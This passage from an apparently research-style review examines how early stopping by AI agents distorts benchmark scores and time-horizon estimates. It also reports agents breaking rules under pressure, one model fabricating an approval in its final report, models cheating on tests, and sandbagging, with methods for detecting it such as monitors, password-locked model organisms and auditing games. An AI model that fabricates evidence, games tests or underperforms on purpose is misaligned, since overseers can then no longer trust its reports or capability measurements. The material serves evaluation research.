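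These agents may have lacked a workable plan more than persistence. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan et al., 2026) restored 223 failed bug-fixing runs to a point before the agent first edited the code. Given a repair plan from a separate model call, the agent then fixed 79 of the bugs (35.4%). Some of these runs might have succeeded without the plan, and they resumed well before the original stopping point, so they don't measure the effect of overruling an agent's decision to stop. Vasudevan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their patient-care cases, where giving Gemini Flash a verified route raised its strict success rate from 29.8% to 91.5%. An evaluator measuring persistence should therefore keep hints out of the continuation message, because any gain could come from the hints.

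Some harnesses are now built to prompt the agent to continue whenever it ends its turn. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours for machine-learning competitions. Agents won medals more often in one long session with short continue prompts than with four methods that divided the time into separate sessions. The long session also let the agent organise its own search, so the prompts may explain only part of the gain.

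### Damage from needless continuation

Agents can break correct work even when nobody forces them to continue. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) tested every version of the code that agents produced while fixing bugs. In successful runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 took a median of 54% of its steps after it had fixed the bug, and GPT-6 Luna took 36%. Most of the extra work in the study was checking and exploring. Across the settings where the study tracked patches, 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct fix ended with a broken one, including 4% for GPT-6 Luna. The rate could be higher after a continue message, which suggests to the agent that something is missing.

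Damage matters most when the harness continues every run without knowing which ones are finished. With the rates from the invented experiment (a 25% gain and 5% damage), continuation raises the total number of successes only if:

share of unfinished runs > damage / (gain + damage) = 0.05 / 0.30 = 1/6

If 100 of 1,000 stops are unfinished, for example, continuing all 1,000 gains 25 successes and loses 45. The evaluator can avoid these losses by saving the original submission before sending the message. Using a language model to choose which runs to restart may not prevent such losses. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), restarting at the best point would have raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, but following GPT-6 Astra's judgements would have lowered it by 0.07. The model judges tended to restart failing runs too late and also restarted runs that were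 going to succeed.

#### Broken rules and false reports

Pressure to finish can also lead agents to cheat. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment without a required signature. The right decision was to do part of the work and report the obstacle. In the persistent condition, the instructions told the agent to finish the task, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times.

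Persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated it. It also raised the median number of input tokens per run from 255,000 to 934,000. Half of the runs that broke a rule only in the persistent condition did so before the harness sent any message, so the opening instructions alone can lead to violations. Lee and colleagues also tested a placebo message that said only that it was automatic. It made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons, which suggests that the instruction to continue mattered more than the interruption. A continuation test could include the same placebo.

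Some agents invented evidence that they had completed the task properly. Muse Glimmer 30B needed a finance chief's signature on a regulatory return. It recorded an approval that nobody had given, submitted the return, and presented the approval as fact in its final report. These rates don't apply to feasible tasks, where an agent can finish without breaking a rule. But evaluators often run continuation tests on tasks that no agent has solved, and some of those may be impossible, so they should check how an agent reached its result before counting a continued run as a success.

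## How early stops change capability estimates

An evaluator who has found the early stops in a test still has to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts and succeeds in 90. Of its 110 failures, 40 are early stops. The evaluator continues all 40, and ten of them succeed. These runs can produce four different scores:

| Treatment of the 40 early stops | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
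| Count them as failures | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| Drop them | 90 / 160 | 56% |
| Count them as successes | 130 / 200 | 65% |
| Continue them and count the results | 100 / 200 | 50% |

The first and third scores are bounds, so the score for this set of 200 must lie between 45% and 65%, whatever the 40 runs would have achieved. The bounds don't include ordinary sampling error, which is about 7 percentage points in either direction for the 45% score, even if the runs are independent.

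The fourth score is the corrected estimate:

corrected score = (successes + early stops × continuation success rate) / runs

Here the continuation success rate is 10/40, or 25%. With 40 continued runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 40%, so the corrected score could be from 48% to 53%. An evaluator who continues only some of the early-stopped runs can use the same formula, provided they choose those runs at random.

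The 50% is still a cautious estimate of ability, because an agent that fails after being told to continue may be capable of the task. The 45% measured without continuations is the better figure for a customer who will run the agent with nothing prompting it to resume if it stops early.

### Why dropping early stops overstates ability

Dropping the 40 runs that stopped early amounts to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the other 160. At that rate, 22 or 23 would have succeeded, but only ten did when the evaluator continued them.

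The assumption usually fails because early stops cluster on hard tasks. Suppose that half of the 200 runs were on short tasks and half on long ones:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Successes | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Early stops | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Early stops that succeed when continued | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Plain score | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Score without the early stops | 74% | 31% | 56% |
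| Upper bound | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Corrected score | 72% | 28% | 50% |

Long tasks make up half of the original runs but only 65 of the 160 that remain after dropping the abandoned runs, so the test has become easier. Restoring equal weight to short and long tasks lowers the estimate from 56% to 52%. The remaining two points of error arise because the abandoned runs were less likely to succeed than other runs on tasks of similar length.

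Dropping early stops can also reverse a comparison between models. A second agent might have the same 90 successes but keep working and fail in the 40 runs that the first agent abandoned. It would score 45%, compared with 56% for the first agent. In the extreme, an agent that abandoned every run it was going to fail would score 100%.

Evaluators can reasonably exclude runs that stopped early if the cause had nothing to do with the task, such as a random server crash. They should still calculate the success rate for each task first and then average those rates, so that tasks with more excluded runs don't count for less.

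### Repeated attempts

Many evaluations report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can hide random early stops, especially when k is large. Suppose an agent would solve a task in 60% of attempts if it always kept working, but it quits half of its attempts early at random. Its success rate is then 30%, a loss of 30 percentage points. The same early stops lower pass@5 by 16 points, from 99% to 83%, and pass@10 by only three points, from almost 100% to 97%.

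If an agent quits a particular task on every attempt, pass@k stays at zero however large k is, and the result looks like inability. Consistent failure is common. METR reports that an agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would probably reveal little about the tasks it always failed, so a continuation test is most useful on those.

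An evaluator can find early stops by running each task several times and looking at each task's results separately. If an agent solves a task in two of six runs, the evaluator can check whether the other four failed after a serious attempt or stopped after a few steps.

Extra attempts can raise success rates even without extra budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget this way raised success from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-bench Pro. Most of the single runs on SWE-bench Pro had ended with tokens unspent, so some of the gain there may have come from using them. On 12 difficult mathematics problems, however, three of the newest models in the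 study did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

### From success rates to time horizons

METR's time horizon turns success rates into a length of task, and a modest error in the first can become a large error in the second. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of their time-horizon paper, fit this curve to each agent's results:

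probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. With logarithms to base 2, β measures how much success declines each time the task length doubles.

A slope of 0.6 per doubling is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

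Rearranging the formula gives the horizon implied by a success rate p on tasks of length t:

log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

If an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs on four-hour tasks, its log-odds of success are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 per doubling gives −0.68, so the horizon is 0.68 doublings below four hours, or about 2.5 hours. If continuing the runs that stopped early raises the success rate to 50%, the horizon rises to four hours, an increase of about 60%.

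If all 200 runs in the first example had been on four-hour tasks, the four scores would imply these horizons:

| Treatment of the early stops | Score | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 45% | 3.2 hours |
| Continued | 50% | 4.0 hours |
| Dropped | 56% | 5.3 hours |
| Successes | 65% | 8.2 hours |

A real estimate uses tasks of many lengths, so a correction at one length has less influence than it does here. The slope also isn't constant. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a constant slope. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. For an agent with a horizon of a few minutes, correcting a handful of early stops could therefore change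 the horizon greatly. For horizons of several hours, a constant slope is a better approximation.

### Early stops that become more common with task length

Early stops can change the slope as well as the horizon. Suppose an agent would have a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 if it always kept working. The table shows what the evaluator would measure if the agent lost some of its successes by stopping early. In the third column, the agent loses none of its successes on tasks of up to 30 minutes, then 5% at one hour, 10% at two, 20% at four, 40% at eight and 60% at 16. In the fourth column, it loses 20% of its successes at every length.

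| Task length | No early stops | More early stops on longer tasks | Same loss at every length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 92% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 86% | 69% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 73% | 61% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 58% | 52% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 21% | 28% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 9% | 19% |
| **Fitted slope** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **50% horizon** | 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
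| **80% horizon** | 48 minutes | 44 minutes | 11 minutes |

When early stops are more common on longer tasks, the curve becomes steeper. The 50% horizon falls by more than a third, but the 80% horizon barely moves because it depends mainly on short tasks. An evaluator using only the 80% horizon would miss the problem. This pattern is probably the more realistic one, because in the SkillHorizon results described in the first section, very early final answers made up a much larger share of failures on the longest tasks than on the shortest.

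If the agent quits equally often on tasks of every length, its success rate can't get close to 100% even on easy tasks, so the curve becomes flatter. This mainly lowers the 80% horizon.

A steep slope isn't evidence of early stops by itself, because ability can also decline quickly as tasks get longer. But the change in slope affects the correction. With the measured slope of about 0.8, raising success on four-hour tasks from 40% to 50% seems to increase the horizon by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.6. The evaluator should therefore add the results of the continued runs to the data and refit the whole curve.

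### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR allowed 32 million tokens per run, the highest budget it had used until then.

To check whether the token budget was enough, METR plotted the time horizon the model would have had at each smaller budget, counting a run as a failure if the agent had not finished within that budget. The model used its tokens productively, but the gain beyond 5 million tokens was modest. METR concluded that the models it plotted were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets.

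For some models, the curve jumped at the very end, when METR's scaffold reminded agents to submit and some then submitted work that passed. These agents had kept working after they had a good solution, which is the opposite of stopping early. Without the reminder, the harness would have cut them off and METR would have counted their runs as failures. The jump also means that the earlier part of the curve partly measures when agents submit, not when they first have a working solution.

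#### Removing faulty tasks

METR also read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some had failed because the task was ambiguous or required something the agent didn't have. Excluding seven such tasks raised the horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

METR calls this procedure highly biased because it examined only failed runs. A reviewer who looks only for unfair failures will find reasons to raise the score but none to lower it. For example, a bug in a task's scoring code might accept wrong answers, and nobody would notice without reading the successful runs. Correcting for early stops introduces the same bias, so an evaluator who reads failures to find work that deserved more time should also read some successes to find lucky guesses and cheating.

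Removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion, so it didn't change the comparison between the two models. Early stops are more likely to change such comparisons because some models quit far more often than others, whereas a faulty task is faulty for every agent.

In the same report, a monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14. Scoring those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures reduced the horizon estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, a drop of more than a quarter. Miscounting a similar number of early stops on the same tasks could have had just as large an effect.

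### Why a flat budget curve cannot rule out early stops

A budget curve shows how the score changes when the harness allows more tokens, but not what an agent would have done with tokens it chose not to use. If an agent submits an unfinished answer after 3 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at 5 million, 10 million and 32 million. In the first example, if all 40 early stops came within the first tenth of the budget, the curve could be flat at 45% from there on. Doubling the budget would not change the score, but continuing the stopped runs would raise it to 50%.

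Kwa and colleagues found similar plateaus. Most of the models they studied stopped improving far below their token limit. One of these was o1, and half of its sampled failures were premature abandonments, so a model can plateau and also often stop early.

McFadyen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with far larger budgets than usual. A submission didn't end the run. In one condition, the harness only confirmed that it had saved the answer and prompted the model to refine it or try something substantially different. The model could submit up to 999 times, and a run counted as a success if any submission was correct.

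The table compares how much the models gained in this condition from a larger budget than usual with how much they gained after their first submission, for four of the benchmarks. FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many fields.

| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain after the first submission |
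|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 to 30 million tokens | 0.3 points | 12.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 8.3 points | 9.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 to 10 million | 11.4 points | 5.3 points |

On SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget barely raised the success rate, but letting the models continue after their first submission raised it by 12.7 percentage points. A harness that ended each run at the first submission would have missed that gain at any budget.

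Only part of this gain comes from correcting early stops. Some first submissions were probably careful but wrong, and extra submissions also give a model extra guesses. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so crediting the best submission overstated their capability. This was less of a problem on SWE-bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they found it.

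Most runs did not use their whole budget, even though the agents were invited to continue. The harness ended a run when another language model judged that the last three or more submissions were essentially the same. In the condition without feedback, this rule ended 92% of runs on SWE-bench Pro and 94% on FrontierMath, but only 66% on Terminal-Bench, where the rest ran out of tokens. Some of the repeated answers were correct, so these percentages aren't rates of early stops, but most agents still had tokens left when the curves flattened. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat a flat curve as a property of their test procedure, and don't rule out larger gains from a different scaffold or from using the same tokens differently.

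An evaluator can make a budget curve more informative by also plotting the share of runs still active at each point. If success has stopped rising at 5 million tokens and 90% of runs are still active, extra budget probably doesn't help. If only 10% are active, the flat curve gives little evidence of how the stopped agents would have done with more work.

### How one scoring decision changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result

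In June 2026, METR (2026) published a result for GPT-5.6 Sol that depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating attempts. In these runs, the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. For example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

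| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

These are the same three treatments as in the 200-run example, but here the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

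When an agent cheats, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore understate the agent's ability, as it can with an early stop. The evaluator could fix the bug the agent exploited and run the task again, which would be the equivalent of a continuation test. METR notes that prompts and exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats. The cheating rate, like the rate of early stops, therefore depends partly on the test.

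The estimates are so sensitive because the test has few tasks that are hard enough for recent models. According to METR (2026), the current version of its test has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. With six runs per task, an agent would attempt these long tasks 186 times. If it stopped early in 10% of those runs, about 19 would be in doubt, and the long tasks are the ones that determine a strong model's horizon. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

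*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so there were too few failures to establish an upper limit. The title of METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". When a model fails only a handful of long tasks, the evaluator can and should read every failed run.

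### When human testers give up

Early stops also affect the task lengths used in the calculation, because METR's human testers gave up on some attempts. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. On the main set of software tasks in the original study, 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded.

Some of the failures had little to do with ability. Kwa and colleagues report that testers sometimes abandoned tasks for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. Testers earned bonuses for success and for speed, so a stuck tester could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or moving on to another task.

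Leaving out people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed a long time are more likely to give up. Suppose five testers would need 3, 4, 5, 8 and 12 hours for a task, and the two slowest quit. The geometric mean is 3.9 hours for the remaining three, but 5.7 hours for all five. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks like this would get a time horizon of 3.9 hours instead of 5.7.

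The bias is probably largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. In the current test, METR measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, so most of these tasks have no usable times to correct.

Kwa and colleagues also applied the time-horizon formula to their human testers. It gave a horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though testers could spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low, because many of the failures seemed to result from how they paid the testers. If an agent has learned to give up on tasks it could finish, its horizon can be too low for the same reason.

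*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post of 29 November (ErnestScribbler, 2026), estimated that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because longer task lengths raise the horizons of all models together. Early stops by agents need not affect all models equally. If newer models quit less often than older ones, part of the measured progress will be progress in persistence.

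The measured horizon falls when people or agents give up, but other errors raise it. METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because its testers had less background knowledge of each task than someone who does that work every day. So the true horizon isn't necessarily higher than the published one, even if the published one wasn't corrected for either kind of early stop.

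### What to publish

Readers can judge the effect of early stops only if the evaluator publishes enough to recalculate the score. The most useful additions are:

- **The early-stop rate by task length**, with the number of runs in each range. In the example with short and long tasks, the rates were 5% and 35%, so the score on long tasks was much less certain. The overall rate of 20% would have concealed this.
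- **Both bounds**, for each range of lengths and for the time horizon. If the upper bound lies beyond what the test can measure, it is better to write "over 16 hours" than to print a precise number.
- **The continuation estimate**, with the number of runs continued, the number that succeeded, the exact message and the extra budget. If the evaluator continued only a sample, the report should explain how they chose it.
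- **The budget curve**, together with the share of runs still active at each point.
- **The rules for ending a run**, including every limit, the number of submissions allowed and any reminder to submit.

Evaluators often don't report the limits they set on a run. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 papers, developers' reports, leaderboards and other sources that reported results on the benchmarks used in their study. Of these, 42 did not state a token budget and 28 did not state how many submissions a run allowed.

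The confidence interval should also reflect the correction. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs and fitting the curve to each sample. An evaluator can do the same, replacing each early stop with the result of its continuation before every fit. If several continuations of a run gave different results, the evaluator can draw one at random each time, so that the interval also includes the uncertainty about what the agent would have achieved had it continued.

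## Telling giving up from deliberate underperformance

A corrected score shows how well an agent can do a task, but not why it did worse at first. An agent that gives up may have reached the limit of its ability, have a habit of stopping, or have learned in training to avoid the subject. It may also be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags these tests could be released with too few. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this danger from that of a model holding back effort on safety work, such as searching code for security flaws. Early stops are especially hard to judge in safety work because there is usually no answer key. If a model reports three easy flaws and ends its review, the evaluator may never learn that it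 missed a fourth.

### Three ways to estimate sandbagging

Evaluators can compare a model's ordinary score with its score after good elicitation, meaning the best prompts, tools and training they can provide:

elicitation gap = well-elicited score − ordinary score

A sandbagging model should have a large gap between its ability and its normal performance, but a model that quits too soon also has one. o1 gained 11 points in the second PaperBench scaffold, and quitting too soon can explain that gap without a hidden motive.

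Evaluators can also compare sensitive tasks, such as breaking into a server, with harmless tasks of similar difficulty:

selective gap = score on matched harmless tasks − score on sensitive tasks

A model that is generally weak or quits easily should do badly on both the sensitive tasks and the tasks matched to them. However, matching the tasks well is hard. If the sensitive tasks take longer, an agent that abandons long tasks will do worse on them whatever their subject.

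*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that largely avoids this problem. The model answers harmless data-analysis questions that its instructions present as a test of whether it could falsify research. According to the instructions, it has answered ten questions correctly, models with more than ten correct answers will have their capacity for sabotage removed, and it must score low on the current question to remain deployed. An evaluator can ask the same questions with and without this story, so difficulty can't explain a difference in scores. But the story practically tells the model to fail, so a low score could partly reflect obedience to a hint. A low score would also show only that the model is willing to sandbag, not that it did so in any earlier test.

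Refusal training can also produce a selective gap, and it doesn't always look like refusal. *Won't vs. Can't*, a post about work by Anthropic's alignment researchers, reports that Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, could draw pictures with keyboard characters but often claimed it couldn't when users asked for a subject it perceived as harmful. An evaluator following the codebook described earlier would label this as giving up, because the model says it can't do the task.

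The provider may also have weakened the model on purpose. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's description of safeguards that "limit Claude's effectiveness" for requests about developing frontier language models. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls these the "initial version", so the current ones may differ. Evaluators should ask the provider about such safeguards before they attribute a performance gap on only some tasks to the model.

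A third approach is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it planned to fail. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reasoning traces. Early stops also make this evidence harder to interpret. An agent that quits out of habit may falsely claim to be running out of tokens, which looks like a cover story, and one that quits deliberately may write nothing about its intent.

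Models may not write down that they recognise a test. In audits of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic found signs of this recognition in 7.6% of turns, and in most of those turns the signs appeared only in the model's internal activations. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an intention to sandbag on programming tasks and then wrote correct code, so an evaluator who finds such a statement still has to check whether the score fell.

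### Early stops mistaken for sandbagging

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 200 runs on sensitive tasks and 200 on matched harmless ones, then continues every early stop:

| | Sensitive tasks | Matched tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 80 | 120 |
| Early stops | 60 | 10 |
| Early stops that succeed when continued | 24 | 2 |
| Ordinary score | 40% | 60% |
| Score after continuation | 52% | 61% |

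The agent seems to be hiding 20 points of ability on the ordinary scores, but the gap shrinks to nine points after the continuation tests. With 200 independent runs in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −1 to 19 points, so the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because the sensitive tasks are slightly harder, the provider's filters blocked some replies, or the agent gave some wrong answers on purpose.

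The other 11 points come from runs that the agent ended early. Continuation added 12 points on the sensitive tasks and only one on the matched tasks. This shows that the agent could have done more, but it doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance. The evaluator still has to explain why the agent stopped early in 30% of the sensitive runs and only 5% of the matched ones.

The evaluator can check task length first. If most of the 60 early stops were on tasks longer than four hours, and the matched set contains few tasks that long, the agent may simply quit long tasks. If the difference remains among tasks of equal length, the evaluator can give the agent the harmless tasks with a sensitive description. An increase in early stops would show that the agent was responding to the apparent subject.

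### Sandbagging hidden by discarding early stops

Now suppose a different model sandbags only by giving up. It succeeds in 120 of 200 matched runs and never stops early in them. In the 200 sensitive runs, it succeeds in 80, deliberately gives up in 66, and fails the other 54 despite trying.

The model's ordinary scores are again 40% and 60%. An evaluator who drops the early stops as noise will calculate 80/134, or 60%, for the sensitive tasks. The gap disappears because dropping them removes every run in which the model sandbagged.

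Continuing those runs can hide the behavior too. If 40 of the 66 succeed when continued, the score on sensitive tasks rises to 120/200, or 60%, the same as on the other tasks. This is a good estimate of what the model can do, but the equal scores don't show that it never holds back. The evidence that it does is in the original endings, where the model stopped early in 33% of sensitive runs and none of the others.

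A model more determined to underperform might keep working and fail deliberately. Its score would then stay at 40% in the continuation test, and its early stops would look like inability. A failed continuation is therefore weak evidence that an agent was honest about its limits.

Evaluators should publish the ordinary score, the score after continuation and the early-stop rate, with separate figures for sensitive and matched tasks. The score after continuation is more useful for judging how dangerous the model could be, while how the runs originally ended is more useful for judging whether the model's other test results can be trusted.

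### METR's position and its checks

METR considers the runs labelled as giving up in MALT worth investigating, but not necessarily evidence of sandbagging. METR also searched its existing runs for other sandbagging behaviors and found none, so MALT has no natural examples of most of its sandbagging categories, including the most severe.

METR expects that real sandbagging could look like a weaker model's work or a higher refusal rate. Any single transcript might look normal, so METR suggests comparing performance across tasks and tests. This is another reason to calculate early-stop rates by topic.

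#### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 and concluded that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, or strategically underperforming (*Progress Report*, 2025). METR based this conclusion partly on an AI review of the model's reasoning, which also found many cases of cheating and so could detect at least some misconduct. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model.

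METR published more detail about its check of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning:

| Source | Transcripts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 31 | Monitor, with human review of flagged runs |
| Tests of planning to subvert oversight | 20 | Monitor, with human review of flagged runs |
| Scenarios that offer a chance to cause harm, such as blackmail | 30 | Human review of every run |

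The monitor flagged seven of its 51 transcripts as possible sandbagging, and METR's reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. They found no sign in the 81 transcripts that the model had considered sandbagging.

Only the 31 RE-Bench transcripts came from a test of ability, and 11 of those were from an early version of the model. METR had previously found that its monitor caught 79% of artificial sandbagging examples. At that detection rate, even if 12% of RE-Bench runs had contained visible reasoning about sandbagging, the monitor would still have had about a 5% chance of catching none in 31 runs. The check therefore can't rule out sandbagging in a modest share of runs, or sandbagging that never appears in the reasoning.

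METR calls its evidence "weak", describes the sample as very limited, and writes that it might not have found direct evidence of sandbagging even if the model had been doing it. It gave more weight to the model's overall results, which matched other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations. These results are better evidence against a large reduction in performance than a moderate one, because METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was so uncertain. OpenAI also assured METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, but METR did not verify this.

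#### Checks on 2026 models

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and found that a substantial amount of it was about the test environment. Yet the most visible misconduct was cheating, which raises a score rather than lowers it. METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was easy to see, but warned that a later model with less visible misconduct could be more worrying because it may have learned to avoid detection.

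Anthropic also looks for falling scores during training. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on one of the company's safety reports, describes a review by Anthropic staff of cases where a later version of the model scored much lower than an earlier one. They found no explicit sandbagging but acknowledged that they could easily have missed subtle cases. A model that had started quitting more often by the later version would show the same kind of decline as one that was sandbagging, so a review like this should also check how the runs ended.

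*Sandbagging*, an unofficial summary, reports that Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging in Claude Mythos Preview. Of these, 597 covered biology tasks and came from a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Such a version is a useful control for early stops, because if an agent gives up on biology tasks that its helpful-only version completes, refusal training is the most likely cause. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging in the more recent Mythos 5.1.

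### The auditing games

Nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model is sandbagging, so researchers can't use one to measure how well a detection method works. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI solved this by training models to underperform. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were hiding ability.

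The red team trained two of the models to sandbag by imitating a much smaller model unless their input contained a hidden password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on cybersecurity tasks with tools. Oak's password was tool descriptions indented by two spaces instead of four. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages.

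The blue team first had 160 person-hours to examine the five models without training them, and it classified one correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and declared only Cedar safe to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

| Method | Sandbagging models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some clues in Oak | Many false alarms |
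| Changing the prompt | Little gain for Cedar, eight points for Oak on cybersecurity | Sometimes equal or larger gains |
| Measuring internal signs of deception | Worked for Cedar, not for Oak | False alarms caused by odd habits |
| Training on one correct demonstration of the task | Restored full performance | Gains of ten points in some cases |
| Training on a different task | Worked for Cedar, not for Oak | Some gains |
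| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain |

Reading transcripts failed partly because the blue team's expectations affected what it found suspicious. The red team had made one harmless model, Yew, by padding a copy of a small model to look larger. The blue team found it suspicious that Yew kept repeating failed commands, although Yew was working as well as it could. An evaluator who expects a strong model to persist could misread an early stop in the same way.

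Training on a single demonstration was the most successful method. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's cybersecurity tasks, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. Training therefore improved Oak beyond the ability it had been hiding, so the gain from training can greatly overstate the amount of sandbagging.

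None of these methods has been shown to distinguish deliberate underperformance from a habit of stopping. The games didn't test this distinction, because both sandbagging models imitated a weaker model and none of the harmless ones habitually quit. A demonstration of a completed task would probably also teach a habitual quitter to continue, and its improvement would look like that of a model that had been sandbagging.

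Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, because removal only has to leave no model underperforming, while detection must also avoid flagging harmless models as sandbagging. They recommend that developers train models on the tested tasks before measuring dangerous abilities. For an evaluator who mainly needs an accurate score, this training would also deal with habitual early stops.

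Real sandbagging could be harder to remove than the red team's version, which was a fixed response trained into its models. A model with its own reasons to underperform might behave well during training and sandbag again later. Real sandbagging could also be easier to detect, because the model might have to reason visibly about when to fail. The games used few models and only tasks with clear correct answers, so they don't provide reliable detection rates for open-ended work.

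### Detection methods from 2026

Several newer methods use the model's internal state. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, took an internal value that differed between sandbagging and honest behavior and set it to the level it has during honest behavior. In 11 password-locked models, this restored 94% to 101% of the missing performance.

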